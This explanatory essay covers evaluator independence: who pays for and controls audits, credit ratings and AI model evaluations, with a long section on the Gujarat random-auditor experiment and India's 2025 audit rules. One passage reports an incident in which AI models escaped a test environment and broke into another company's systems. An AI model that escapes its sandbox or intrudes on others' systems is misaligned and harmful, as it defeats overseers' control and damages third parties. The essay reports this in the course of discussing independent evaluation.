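# Separating who profits from an evaluation from who controls its content

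## How an evaluator's income can influence its findings

An evaluator is a person or body that tests, rates or audits something and reports on it. The evaluated party is the company whose product, security or conduct the evaluator judges, such as the seller of a bond, the sponsor of a drug trial, a manufacturer or an AI developer. In many fields the evaluated party also pays for the evaluation, so the evaluator's income depends on the goodwill of the company it judges. This is called revenue dependence. The investors, patients, shoppers and governments who rely on the report usually pay nothing and have no say in who writes it. A firewall is a rule or structure that stops those with a financial stake in a result from influencing it.

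Companies pay for evaluations of their products mostly for practical reasons. A report has many scattered users, who can read its findings for free once they are public. The company also has the product, the records and often the best technical knowledge. It could assess itself instead. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), guidance on AI from a US Commerce Department agency, says that internal assessments have better access to the relevant material but warns that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

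### Who pays for which evaluation

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, usually given as a letter grade, with AAA the highest. Investors use the rating, but the bond's issuer normally chooses and pays the rating agency, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get an AAA rating from one agency would go to another that would give it. Approaching several evaluators and keeping the one expected to give the most favourable result is called evaluator shopping.

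A sponsored clinical trial tests a drug or device on volunteers, often by comparing people who receive it with people who receive a placebo or an existing treatment. The sponsor, usually the manufacturer, pays for the trial, and doctors and researchers, called investigators, carry it out.

In a product safety test, a laboratory checks samples of a product, such as a kettle or a child's car seat, against a written standard. The manufacturer normally pays for the test, often because retailers or regulators will not accept the product without a certificate.

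An AI model evaluation measures what a model can do (for example, whether it can help someone break into a computer network), how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. Outside evaluators generally take part when the developer invites or hires them, so their funding sometimes comes from donors and sometimes from the developer.

Much of the research on revenue dependence comes from company auditing. US law requires every publicly traded company to pay an independent outside auditor to audit its financial reports. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, traces many of the profession's difficulties to the fact that companies hire, pay and even fire their auditors, who supposedly represent other people.

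### Five powers of the payer

A company that pays for an evaluation may also choose the evaluator, set the fee, decide the scope and method, grant or refuse access, and control publication. Kalkar and colleagues find that the companies building the most capable AI models largely hold all five powers. A reform can remove one of these powers and leave the others intact.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can require a "skilled person" review of a bank or other regulated firm, and it may appoint the reviewer itself instead of letting the firm choose. Even then, the firm pays for the review, and its staff hold most of the records the reviewer needs.

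A contingent fee, whose payment or amount depends on the result, directly rewards a favourable finding. A discount influences findings more slowly. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) describe "low-balling", in which an auditor offers a cheap first audit to build a relationship that could later become profitable through higher fees or sales of other services. Even if a regulator ended both practices in product testing by publishing a fixed price for every car-seat test, a manufacturer could still choose the laboratory with the most lenient reputation.

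Scope and method determine which faults an evaluator can find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside tests of AI models were often run on the final version, shortly before release. Such a test comes too late to prevent any harm the model might do while the developer is using it internally. Giving outsiders control over scope and method also has limits, since a drug company could let independent academics design its trial and still keep the data and the final decision on publication.

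An evaluator's access determines how much of the evidence it sees. In July and August 2026, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. An evaluator with such limited access may miss the most important facts even if it is free to publish everything it learns.

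Better access does not determine who controls the report. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team would have access similar to that of employees and that METR would publish its results. But Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

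Publication rights are the contractual power to decide whether, when and in what form findings appear. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators editorial independence in September 2026. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. The concern is real, but the information a company most wants to protect can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and for a ban on payment contingent on findings. Even under those conditions, a developer could still decide which evaluators to invite back.

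### A model of rehiring

The prospect of being invited back can outweigh a single fee. A simple model, offered as an illustration with invented numbers, uses five quantities:

- *m*, the evaluator's profit per engagement, with one engagement a year;
- *b*, the yearly discount factor, or what a dollar due in a year is worth today;
- *d*, the fall in the chance of being rehired after an adverse report;
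- *q*, the chance that someone detects a false report;
- *L*, the resulting loss to the evaluator, including fines, damages and lost business.

Suppose the evaluator has found a serious fault and must decide whether to report it. Assume also that a client who rehires the evaluator next year will keep doing so indefinitely. The client's future business is then worth *mb* for next year, *mb*² for the year after and so on, which adds up to *m* × *b*/(1−*b*). An honest report reduces the chance of receiving that income by *d*. A false report carries an expected penalty of *qL*. Honesty pays when

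*qL* ≥ *d* × *m* × *b*/(1−*b*).

If the profit on one engagement (*m*) is $100,000 and *b* is 0.9, then *b*/(1−*b*) is 9 and the client's future business is worth $900,000. If an adverse report halves the chance of being rehired (*d* = 0.5), the expected cost of honesty to the evaluator is $450,000. If a dishonest report has a 5% chance of being detected, the evaluator's loss when caught must exceed $9 million, or 90 times the profit on one engagement, to outweigh that cost. A contingent fee that adds a $50,000 bonus for a pass raises the cost of honesty to $500,000 and the necessary loss to $10 million.

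Two arrangements directly change this calculation. Under random assignment, a lottery or rule chooses the evaluator, so an adverse report no longer affects the chance of future work and *d* falls to zero. Back-checks, which independently repeat part of an evaluator's work to measure its accuracy, raise *q*. At a detection rate of 50%, the necessary loss drops from $9 million to $900,000. A field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat changed both *d* and *q*.

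It is harder to establish whether *d* is large in practice. Moore and colleagues cite studies in which companies became more likely to switch auditors after a critical report, but concede that the evidence on whether hiring and firing auditors lowers audit quality is only indirect.

There is a serious argument that the market can supply a large *L* without regulators. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, treats an auditor's future earnings as a bond that it forfeits if it cheats, and regards spreading fee income over many clients as the key ingredient. On the numbers above, an evaluator with ten other clients, each worth $900,000, would lose $9 million if exposure drove them all away, which is just enough to keep it honest. An evaluator with three other clients would have far too little to lose. The argument also requires those clients to leave, which they have reason to do only if investors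 or customers stop trusting the evaluator. AI evaluators are badly placed to spread their income, since their field, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, relies on the goodwill of a small group of high-value companies.

Some evidence from auditing supports the optimists. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) reports that auditors were stricter with larger clients, even though those clients bring in more revenue. Among companies in potential distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a "going concern" report, in which the auditor warns that the business may not survive. In a broader sample, larger clients also had smaller accruals, the accounting adjustments that give managers room to shape reported earnings. The paper attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations. In the model, a large client raises *m*, but a false report about it may also raise *L*.

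The law can push *L* in the other direction. Moore and colleagues cite a 1995 US statute, passed with generous support from the accounting industry, that replaced joint and several liability in securities fraud cases with proportionate liability. An accounting firm that could previously have been liable for all of investors' losses was now liable only for its own share.

The model leaves out at least three things. The first is bribery: an evaluator that takes a single payment for a false report needs no repeat business, so random assignment alone will not stop it. The second is dependence on access. An evaluator that charges nothing has an *m* of zero and so, by the formula, no reason to shade its findings. But developers decide who can examine their models and in what form, and researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats, as the literature reviewed in *Who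 Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) records. For an organisation that exists to study such models, losing access could do more harm than losing a fee. Third, the model assumes that evaluators know the truth and then decide whether to tell it, which psychologists have good reason to doubt.

### Unconscious bias

An evaluator can falsify a report by certifying a product it knows has failed. It can also interpret each ambiguous piece of evidence in the client's favour while sincerely believing the result. Moore and colleagues think this second kind of bias is far more common among auditors than deliberate corruption. They call the process "moral seduction", a gradual build-up of pressures to slant a conclusion that most professionals don't notice in themselves.

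Four researchers offer a hypothesis about how this influence may build over several years, as part of their explanation for how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In their account, an auditor first accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules permit. The next year the client goes slightly further, and the auditor lets it pass because objecting would mean questioning the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor endorses a clear breach, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are both hiding what they have done.

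*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether auditors' judgments favor the company that hires them. The participants were 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor, even though no money depended on the answer. The participants also had reasons to guard against bias. The consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just shut down after a criminal conviction. The difference is statistically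 significant but modest, and hypothetical cases cannot show how much bias affects real audits.

In a second experiment, members of the public acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. After advising their clients, the agents gave a private valuation that the clients would never see, and earned extra money if it was close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of the client's gains and some the hope of future business, but these differences in pay had no statistically significant effect on the private valuations. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their estimates were on average $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

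The experiment shows that a fixed fee and a reward for accuracy were not enough to make these agents impartial. It does not show that pay is harmless, because with only 56 agents spread over three pay schemes and two roles, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The agents had also just advised one side of a negotiation, a more partisan job than an auditor's.

If evaluators favor their clients unconsciously, heavier penalties may do little, because people cannot correct a bias they underestimate. Penalties are also remote and uncertain, while an unhappy client is an immediate problem. Moore and colleagues see more promise in making auditors answer to people whose expertise they respect and whose views they cannot easily guess. Arthur Andersen had such a group internally, the Professional Standards Group, but the firm's leaders overruled its recommendations on Enron. A back-check has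 an advantage over a fine because it can expose an error whatever the motive behind it.

Nelson, a critic of the 2006 article, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before any reform. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied that doing nothing was riskier, and that the auditing industry had used arguments like Nelson's to defend a system from which it profited.

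## Random assignment of auditors in the Gujarat pollution experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly report by an outside environmental auditor. Each factory originally chose and paid its own auditor. In 2009 the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, and four economists began a two-year experiment in which about half the factories in two regions could no longer choose or pay their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They knew of no earlier reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

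### The audit market before the experiment

The High Court of Gujarat created the audits because the board's own inspections seemed to be failing. An audit firm visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

The scheme had several safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors whose reports proved inaccurate. It could also close a plant that failed to submit a report, or cut off its water and electricity.

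None of these safeguards changed who chose the auditor or who set the fee. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). Plants that stayed in the old system and disclosed what they paid reported an average of about 24,000 rupees. But a full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples they reported.

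Neither the board nor industry trusted the results. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave most of them only a cursory review. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board did not follow up on them.

### How the new system worked

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. About nine in ten of the plants that submitted audits were textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 in the old one as a control group. The study excluded the most polluting class of plants, which are audited by engineering colleges rather than private firms.

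Each year, the researchers invited all certified private auditors to take part in the study. More volunteered than the study needed, so the researchers divided the 233 treated plants among them at random, giving more plants to firms with more certified teams. Each plant had to use the auditor it was assigned.

The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of a proper audit and a small profit. It came from a central pool that the researchers had funded with money raised for the study. The experiment therefore did not test whether plants would pay into a common fund from which a separate body pays the evaluators.

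Staff from independent engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen. The colleges could not audit this class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors for work. In the first year, the researchers announced no penalty for inaccuracy.

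In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely those readings vary. They averaged these differences across six water pollutants and across three air pollutants, then combined the two averages:

*Δ*(all) = (*Δ*(water) + *Δ*(air)) / 2.

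An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks would score 0, and one whose pollution readings averaged one standard deviation too low would score −1. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees, so the bonus didn't raise the total cost. Because errors in opposite directions cancel out, the formula penalises consistent bias more than careless measurement.

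In the rehiring model, random assignment reduces *d*, the effect of an adverse report on future work, to zero. In practice, *d* may not have fallen to zero for every auditor, because some also worked for plants in the old system, where a reputation for strictness could still lose them business.

### How the researchers measured true emissions

The back-checks of treated plants measured audit accuracy for that group only. For a fair comparison, the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of control plants near the end of the second year. These visits were also unannounced. The auditors of control plants did not know that back-checks were possible, and the results affected neither their pay nor the board's view of them. The researchers could then compare an auditor's reading of a pollutant with a back-check reading taken at the same plant around the same time.

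A separate survey measured whether plants had become cleaner. Between April and July 2011, about six months after the last audits, survey teams collected 2,953 pollution samples from 408 plants in both groups. This survey included plants that had never submitted an audit report, which mattered because the worst polluters had the most reason not to submit one.

Some of the gap between audit and back-check readings could come from plants deceiving honest auditors. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its pollution controls for the day and turn them off before an unannounced back-check. Duflo and colleagues argue that treated plants had more reason to do this, in which case the study would understate the benefit of the new system. But the practice could also make auditors in the old system look more dishonest than they were.

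### False reports in the old system

The readings for suspended particulate matter, harmful fine particles and droplets in the air, suggest that plants' tricks were not the main cause. Auditors in the control group reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, while the back-checks found that 59% did.

The auditors' readings also clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% there. If plants had been controlling their emissions to stay just within the law, or if the board had set a limit that most could narrowly meet, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster.

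Back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who took no measurements would find it simplest to write down a figure just within the limit, even for a plant far below it. This makes it more likely that auditors invented readings than that they slightly lowered real ones.

Across all pollutants, about 56% of back-check readings in the control group were within the legal limit, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings. The difference of 29 percentage points is the study's estimate of how often auditors falsely reported a reading as compliant.

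### How the auditors' reports changed

The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors still understated pollution at some treated plants. For particulate matter, they put 39% of treated plants just below the limit, but the back-checks found 14% there. That was far closer to the truth than the 73% reported in the control group.

Nine of 42 audit firms in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second worked under both systems at once. The researchers used these firms to test whether the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors. When they compared each firm only with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treated plants than at control plants. The difference across all auditors was 15 points.

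This result rules out the idea that the improvement came from better firms joining the scheme. It also counts against explanations based on higher fees or observation. If a firm had used its higher fees to become more capable, or had behaved better merely because it knew researchers were watching, it should have reported more accurately everywhere.

The same-firm evidence is weaker on accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires pairing audit readings with back-checks, and the researchers had only 1,118 such pairs, compared with more than 13,000 readings from audit reports alone. Within firms, the estimated improvement in accuracy was 0.15 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Firms could also employ several teams, so some may have sent their most careful staff to the plants where they expected back-checks.

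### How much pollution fell

Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treated plants than at control plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, although that estimate on its own is only marginally significant. The study found no clear change in air pollution. In a research summary published through the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, Duflo and colleagues put the overall reduction at 28% without explaining the calculation.

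The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, many of which remained above it. The board's penalties help explain why the reductions came from these plants, since accurate reports put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of being penalized. When the board's own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. When they found pollution above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

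A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the estimated fall in pollution. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They preferred the larger estimate because those plants had histories of violations and very high readings.

The researchers also estimated the costs at about $1,300 per plant, including monitoring and pollution controls, and the benefits of cleaner air and water at about $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive.

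### More inspections did not clearly reduce pollution

The researchers also tested a second policy at the same time, hiring recently retired pollution board staff to inspect a random half of a larger group of plants more often. Duflo and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report to one of the study's funders, gives preliminary results.

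The extra visits roughly doubled the number of inspections, from two a year to four. Plants that got the extra visits received more citations for violations and more threats of closure, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest this was because several steps still separated a visit from a penalty.

The inspections may still have reduced pollution. The estimated fall was about 0.1 standard deviations, half the effect of the new audit system, and both estimates are imprecise. But the result suggests that collecting more evidence about a company may achieve little on its own. A regulator considering random assignment would need to be able and willing to act on the more accurate reports.

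### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved alone. It also paid the treated plants' auditors a flat fee from a central pool and had their work back-checked, and the sample was too small to test each change separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, back-checks would have had to outweigh the rewards of a reputation for leniency. If the researchers had assigned auditors without setting the fee, a plant could have haggled the fee below the cost of real measurements, or an auditor whom the plant could not dismiss might have demanded extra money for a good report. Without back-checks, an auditor could have kept the higher fee, invented the readings and perhaps taken a bribe as well.

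The back-checks alone may have improved auditors' reporting. When the colleges began checking control plants late in the second year, auditors whose work at one plant had recently been back-checked started reporting more accurately at other control plants, even though clients still chose and paid them. The researchers treat this evidence as tentative.

The evidence on the bonus is better because the bonus started a year after the other changes. Auditors at treated plants reported higher pollution from the first season of 2009, so the rest of the package worked without it. Their readings then drifted downward, as expected if the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonus began at the start of 2010, reported pollution at treated plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group.

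The timing suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but the researchers did not randomize who could earn a bonus. Their estimate assumes that nothing else changed for treated plants at the same time. However, the researchers also explained the formula at that time by applying it to each auditor's first-year readings. Some auditors may have become more careful because they saw how closely the back-checks could track their work, regardless of the money.

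The experiment is also limited as evidence about other fields. A second technician can repeat a pollution reading a few days later and obtain the same number, but many evaluations rest on judgment, and two honest evaluators working independently may reach different answers. The psychological research on unconscious bias concerns evaluations of that kind, whereas much of the problem in Gujarat was auditors who apparently took no measurements at all.

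The researchers suggest that assignments might last longer than a year in fields such as financial auditing, where auditors need time to learn a client's books. They measured only two years, and they note that the benefits in Gujarat could fade later, for example if the people who did the back-checks began colluding with auditors.

### What Gujarat did next

The board approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015 that cited the experiment. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped fund the study, says the new scheme called for random allocation of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic experts. Its account of the 2015 scheme does not mention a central pool or an accuracy bonus.

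3ie attributes the adoption partly to unusual local conditions. The courts had long supervised pollution control in Gujarat, citizens were pressing for action, and even industry and the auditors agreed that the old system was failing. The board had also helped run the study. India's 2018 national clean air plan encouraged other states to copy the scheme. But 3ie's summary, last updated in October 2019, includes no figures on whether audits became more accurate once the new rules applied across Gujarat. The evidence of success still comes from the experiment, in which researchers raised the money and ran the lottery.

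### India's Environment Audit Rules, 2025

The national government adopted random assignment in August 2025, when the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules. The rules create a profession of registered environment auditors who will check whether projects comply with pollution, forest and wildlife laws. Government inspectors will continue their own work.

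Under Rule 13, a "random assignment method" will match auditors to projects, but the rule does not specify who will run the lottery or whether an auditor can return to the same project. The rules also refer twice to audits that the "project proponent", the company behind a project, assigns to an auditor. It is unclear whether companies will be able to commission extra audits of their own or will request an audit and then accept whichever auditor the lottery selects. In the first case, a company could still shop for a lenient auditor for any audit outside the lottery.

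The rules also give auditors the power to enter premises, take samples and obtain documents when a government body assigns them the project, but not when the company does.

The rules also don't specify who pays. Rule 14 leaves the amount of the audit fee and the payment procedure to any guidelines the central government may issue. This wording would allow either a fixed fee from a central pool or a fee that the company pays directly. The experiment suggests that this choice matters, since a fee below the cost of measurement would give even a randomly assigned auditor a reason to skip the work.

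The rules are stricter about personal conflicts of interest. Auditors may not have a financial interest in a project, accept gifts from the company or audit a project for which they prepared the environmental impact assessment. The government can suspend or ban those who falsify or suppress data. A designated agency will monitor auditors' performance, but the rules do not require it to repeat a set share of their measurements, which the colleges did in Gujarat. The rules also include no bonus for accuracy.

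Putting the rules into practice has been slow. On December 30, 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change published a list of eligible bidders for the role of designated agency. On March 18, 2026, it appointed the National Productivity Council for five years, according to the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. The council is a government body under the commerce and industry ministry. Its duties include certifying and registering auditors, disciplining them and keeping a public register.

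On May 26, 2026, nine months after the rules took effect, the National Productivity Council announced that application forms for auditors would be available "soon". It also listed the national certification examination as "coming soon". Auditors therefore could not yet join the pool from which a lottery would draw.

### Objections to the national rules

Much of the criticism concerns what happens after an auditor submits a report. Under Rule 16, if an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. Two law students, Nida Adeel and Viraj Thakur, argue in *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, that this reduces the auditor to an adviser. An official could overrule a careful audit that a company had paid for. They would prefer to treat an audit as valid unless someone shows a conflict of interest, a procedural irregularity or a material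 error.

An official with the power to overrule auditors could catch a false report by inspection, much as a back-check does, but could also bury an accurate adverse finding. The rule provides some protection against abuse by requiring the official's side to record its reasons in writing and get approval from a senior civil servant. Adeel and Thakur add that a government audit does not remove concerns about bias when the government owns the company under audit. In the Gujarat experiment, engineering colleges did the back-checks instead of the regulator's own staff.

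Adeel and Thakur also worry that privately commissioned auditors will still favour their clients. One remedy they recommend is random allocation, which Rule 13 provides for. Whether it will solve the problem depends on how many audits companies can arrange outside the lottery and on who ends up paying the fee.

The other main objection is secrecy. The rules require a public list of auditors but not publication of their reports, and an auditor who discloses confidential project information without permission commits professional misconduct. Nivit Kumar Yadav of the Centre for Science and Environment, an environmental group in New Delhi, points out that India has conducted environmental audits for more than three decades and rarely released the findings. Yadav says in Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* that audits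 could become "just another compliance formality" without disclosure.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that audit reports do not always need to be published. The dirtiest plants appear to have responded to the threat of penalties from a regulator that received the reports. Publication matters more where the regulator ignores the reports, as the Gujarat board largely did before the reform, because it would let outsiders see both the violation and the regulator's failure to act on it.

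The environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, defended the rules in June 2026. According to ANI's *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026), he said the government had made audits mandatory for companies with environmental permits and had developed a complete process for outside auditors, which would help industries follow the law. His reported remarks did not address officials' power to overrule auditors or the lack of public reports.

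## Who picks and who pays the credit rating agency

In May 2010, the US Senate passed a bill that would have let a new board, instead of the issuers, choose who rated some bonds, possibly by lottery. Congress then replaced the plan with an order to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to study the idea and write a rule. The SEC finished its study in December 2012 but has not created an assignment system.

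### Why issuers came to pay for ratings

For about 60 years, investors paid for ratings. The Financial Services Roundtable (2011), a trade group for large US financial companies, says that agencies began assessing railroad and corporate bonds in the early twentieth century and sold their reports to investors, individually or by subscription. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

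Rating agencies are often said to have switched from charging investors to charging issuers because investors shared ratings with others who had not paid for them. Americans for Financial Reform (2011), a coalition of more than 250 consumer, labour and other groups, wants to stop issuers from choosing their agency, but accepts that this free riding makes it hard for an agency to support itself through subscriptions.

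Ratings also gained a legal role. In 1975 the SEC began using them in its rule on how much capital brokers must hold, and its staff initially recognised only S&P, Moody's and Fitch, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Ten agencies had SEC recognition in March 2024, but those three earned 91% of the revenue. Where a regulator requires less capital against highly rated bonds, an inflated rating can benefit the investor as well as the issuer.

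### How an issuer can shop for a rating

Ratings shopping is a particular problem in structured finance. A bank pools mortgages or other loans and sells claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. The most junior tranche takes the first losses, and the most senior usually gets an AAA rating. Before hiring an agency, the bank can show the pool to several, learn roughly what grade each would give and pick the most generous.

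According to an SEC description quoted in *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015), an agency typically earns its fee only if it issues the rating, though it sometimes receives a "breakup fee" for its analysis. In practice this is close to a contingent fee, even if no contract mentions a grade.

Shopping can inflate ratings even when every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies assess the same security, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one notch (the step from AA to AA−, for example). The most favourable assessment will be 0.85 notches too high on average, or 1.16 with five agencies. Adding honest agencies can therefore make the published ratings less accurate, though these figures are only illustrative. Random assignment removes this bias because a lottery is as likely to pick the strictest agency as the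 most lenient.

### What changed when S&P began charging issuers

For four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this difference to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's ratings for the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot easily explain the rise, since it should have raised Moody's ratings too.

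S&P's ratings rose only for bonds likely to bring it higher fees and for bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more reason to want a better grade. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

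But S&P's higher ratings may have reflected better information. An issuer that pays for a rating may share confidential accounts and plans, and a company with good news has the most reason to do so. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies began charging issuers, they became better and faster at predicting defaults, relative to investor-paid agencies. The 1970s evidence strongly suggests that the source of payment affected ratings, but it does not settle whether investors were worse off.

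### Better ratings for bigger clients

Efing and Hau looked for favouritism in structured finance. They studied 672 deals (620 European and 52 North American) rated by Moody's, S&P or Fitch, from a market sample covering 1999 to 2011. Many deals had ratings from more than one agency, so the study had 1,404 deal-agency pairs.

They first needed a single number for all the tranche ratings in a deal. For each grade, they estimated the extra yield that investors typically demanded compared with an AAA tranche. They then averaged these yields across the deal:

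*deal rating* = Σ (*tranche's share of the deal* × *extra yield implied by its grade*).

A lower number means better ratings. The measure of the business relationship is the total face value of all securities the agency rated for the same issuer in the six months before and after the deal. These relationships varied widely. Over the whole period, Bank of America gave S&P $157 billion of securities to rate and gave Fitch $89 billion.

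The researchers controlled for late payments on the underlying loans, insurance, cash reserves and other measures of risk. They also controlled for fixed differences between issuers, so the result depends on how different agencies treated the same issuer. When an agency's business with an issuer was one standard deviation larger, its deal rating was better by 41%, or about 4 hundredths of a percentage point for an average deal. (The researchers worked in logarithms, and an exact conversion gives an improvement closer to a third.)

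The favours appeared at all three agencies. They were larger in the boom years of 2004 to 2006 and for deals with many tranches, where outsiders would have more trouble detecting them. The study measures how favourably large clients were rated relative to small ones, so it does not show that small clients received accurate ratings.

Causation could also run the other way, with issuers bringing more business to agencies that already rate them generously. In that case, the correlation would reflect ratings shopping rather than a reward for loyalty. Assigning agencies to issuers at random would address both problems, since an issuer could neither seek out a lenient agency nor threaten to leave a strict one.

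There is some direct evidence that commercial staff had a say in rating criteria. Under a 2004 S&P memorandum, staff discussing the agency's criteria were to consult the managers responsible for client relationships. Efing and Hau quote the memorandum, which the US Justice Department used as evidence in a lawsuit over inflated ratings. The SEC later barred sales staff from taking part in rating decisions.

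### Competition can help or hurt

Work by the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, cited by Americans for Financial Reform, suggests that more competition could make ratings worse in a market that three companies dominate. As Fitch won market share from Moody's and S&P after 2000, ratings became less closely related to the yields that investors demanded, a sign that they contained less information about risk. In the version of the study published in 2011, Becker and Milbourn also reported that ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. These results are consistent with agencies competing for issuers, but Fitch did not gain its market share at random, so other changes in the same industries could explain part of the decline in quality.

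In 2014, the economist Han Xia found a different effect when the new competitor was Egan-Jones, a small agency that investors paid. After Egan-Jones began covering a company, S&P's ratings of that company became more responsive to its credit risk, and S&P's rating changes gave investors more new information. Xia attributed the improvement to S&P's concern for its reputation. In effect, Egan-Jones's rating was a check on S&P that the issuer could not prevent. However, Egan-Jones decided which companies to cover and may have chosen those already attracting more scrutiny.

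Efing and Hau also cite a 2013 comparison by Cornaggia and Cornaggia, which found that ratings from Rapid Ratings, an agency paid by subscribers, were timelier and more accurate than Moody's. This conflicts with the evidence from the 1970s that charging issuers improved predictions. The two comparisons involve different agencies and decades, and an agency's methods may matter as much as who pays it.

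Investors also have an interest in what ratings say. A fund that can hold only highly rated bonds may not want its agency to downgrade one it owns, while an investor betting against a bond would profit from a downgrade. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which participants' ratings favoured their clients' positions. The bias was smaller when the company being rated had more sophisticated investors, who might notice a skewed rating. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

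Another objection is that agencies may simply have been bad at rating securities. stories.finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* points out that almost no new subprime mortgage securities were issued between 2007 and 2009, so S&P had no sales to protect, yet it kept its ratings too high. The article blames unskilled analysts. Its evidence does not exclude a conflict of interest, because S&P may have hoped for future business or wanted to avoid admitting earlier mistakes. Still, removing a bad incentive would not by itself make analysts more skilled.

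### The Franken amendment

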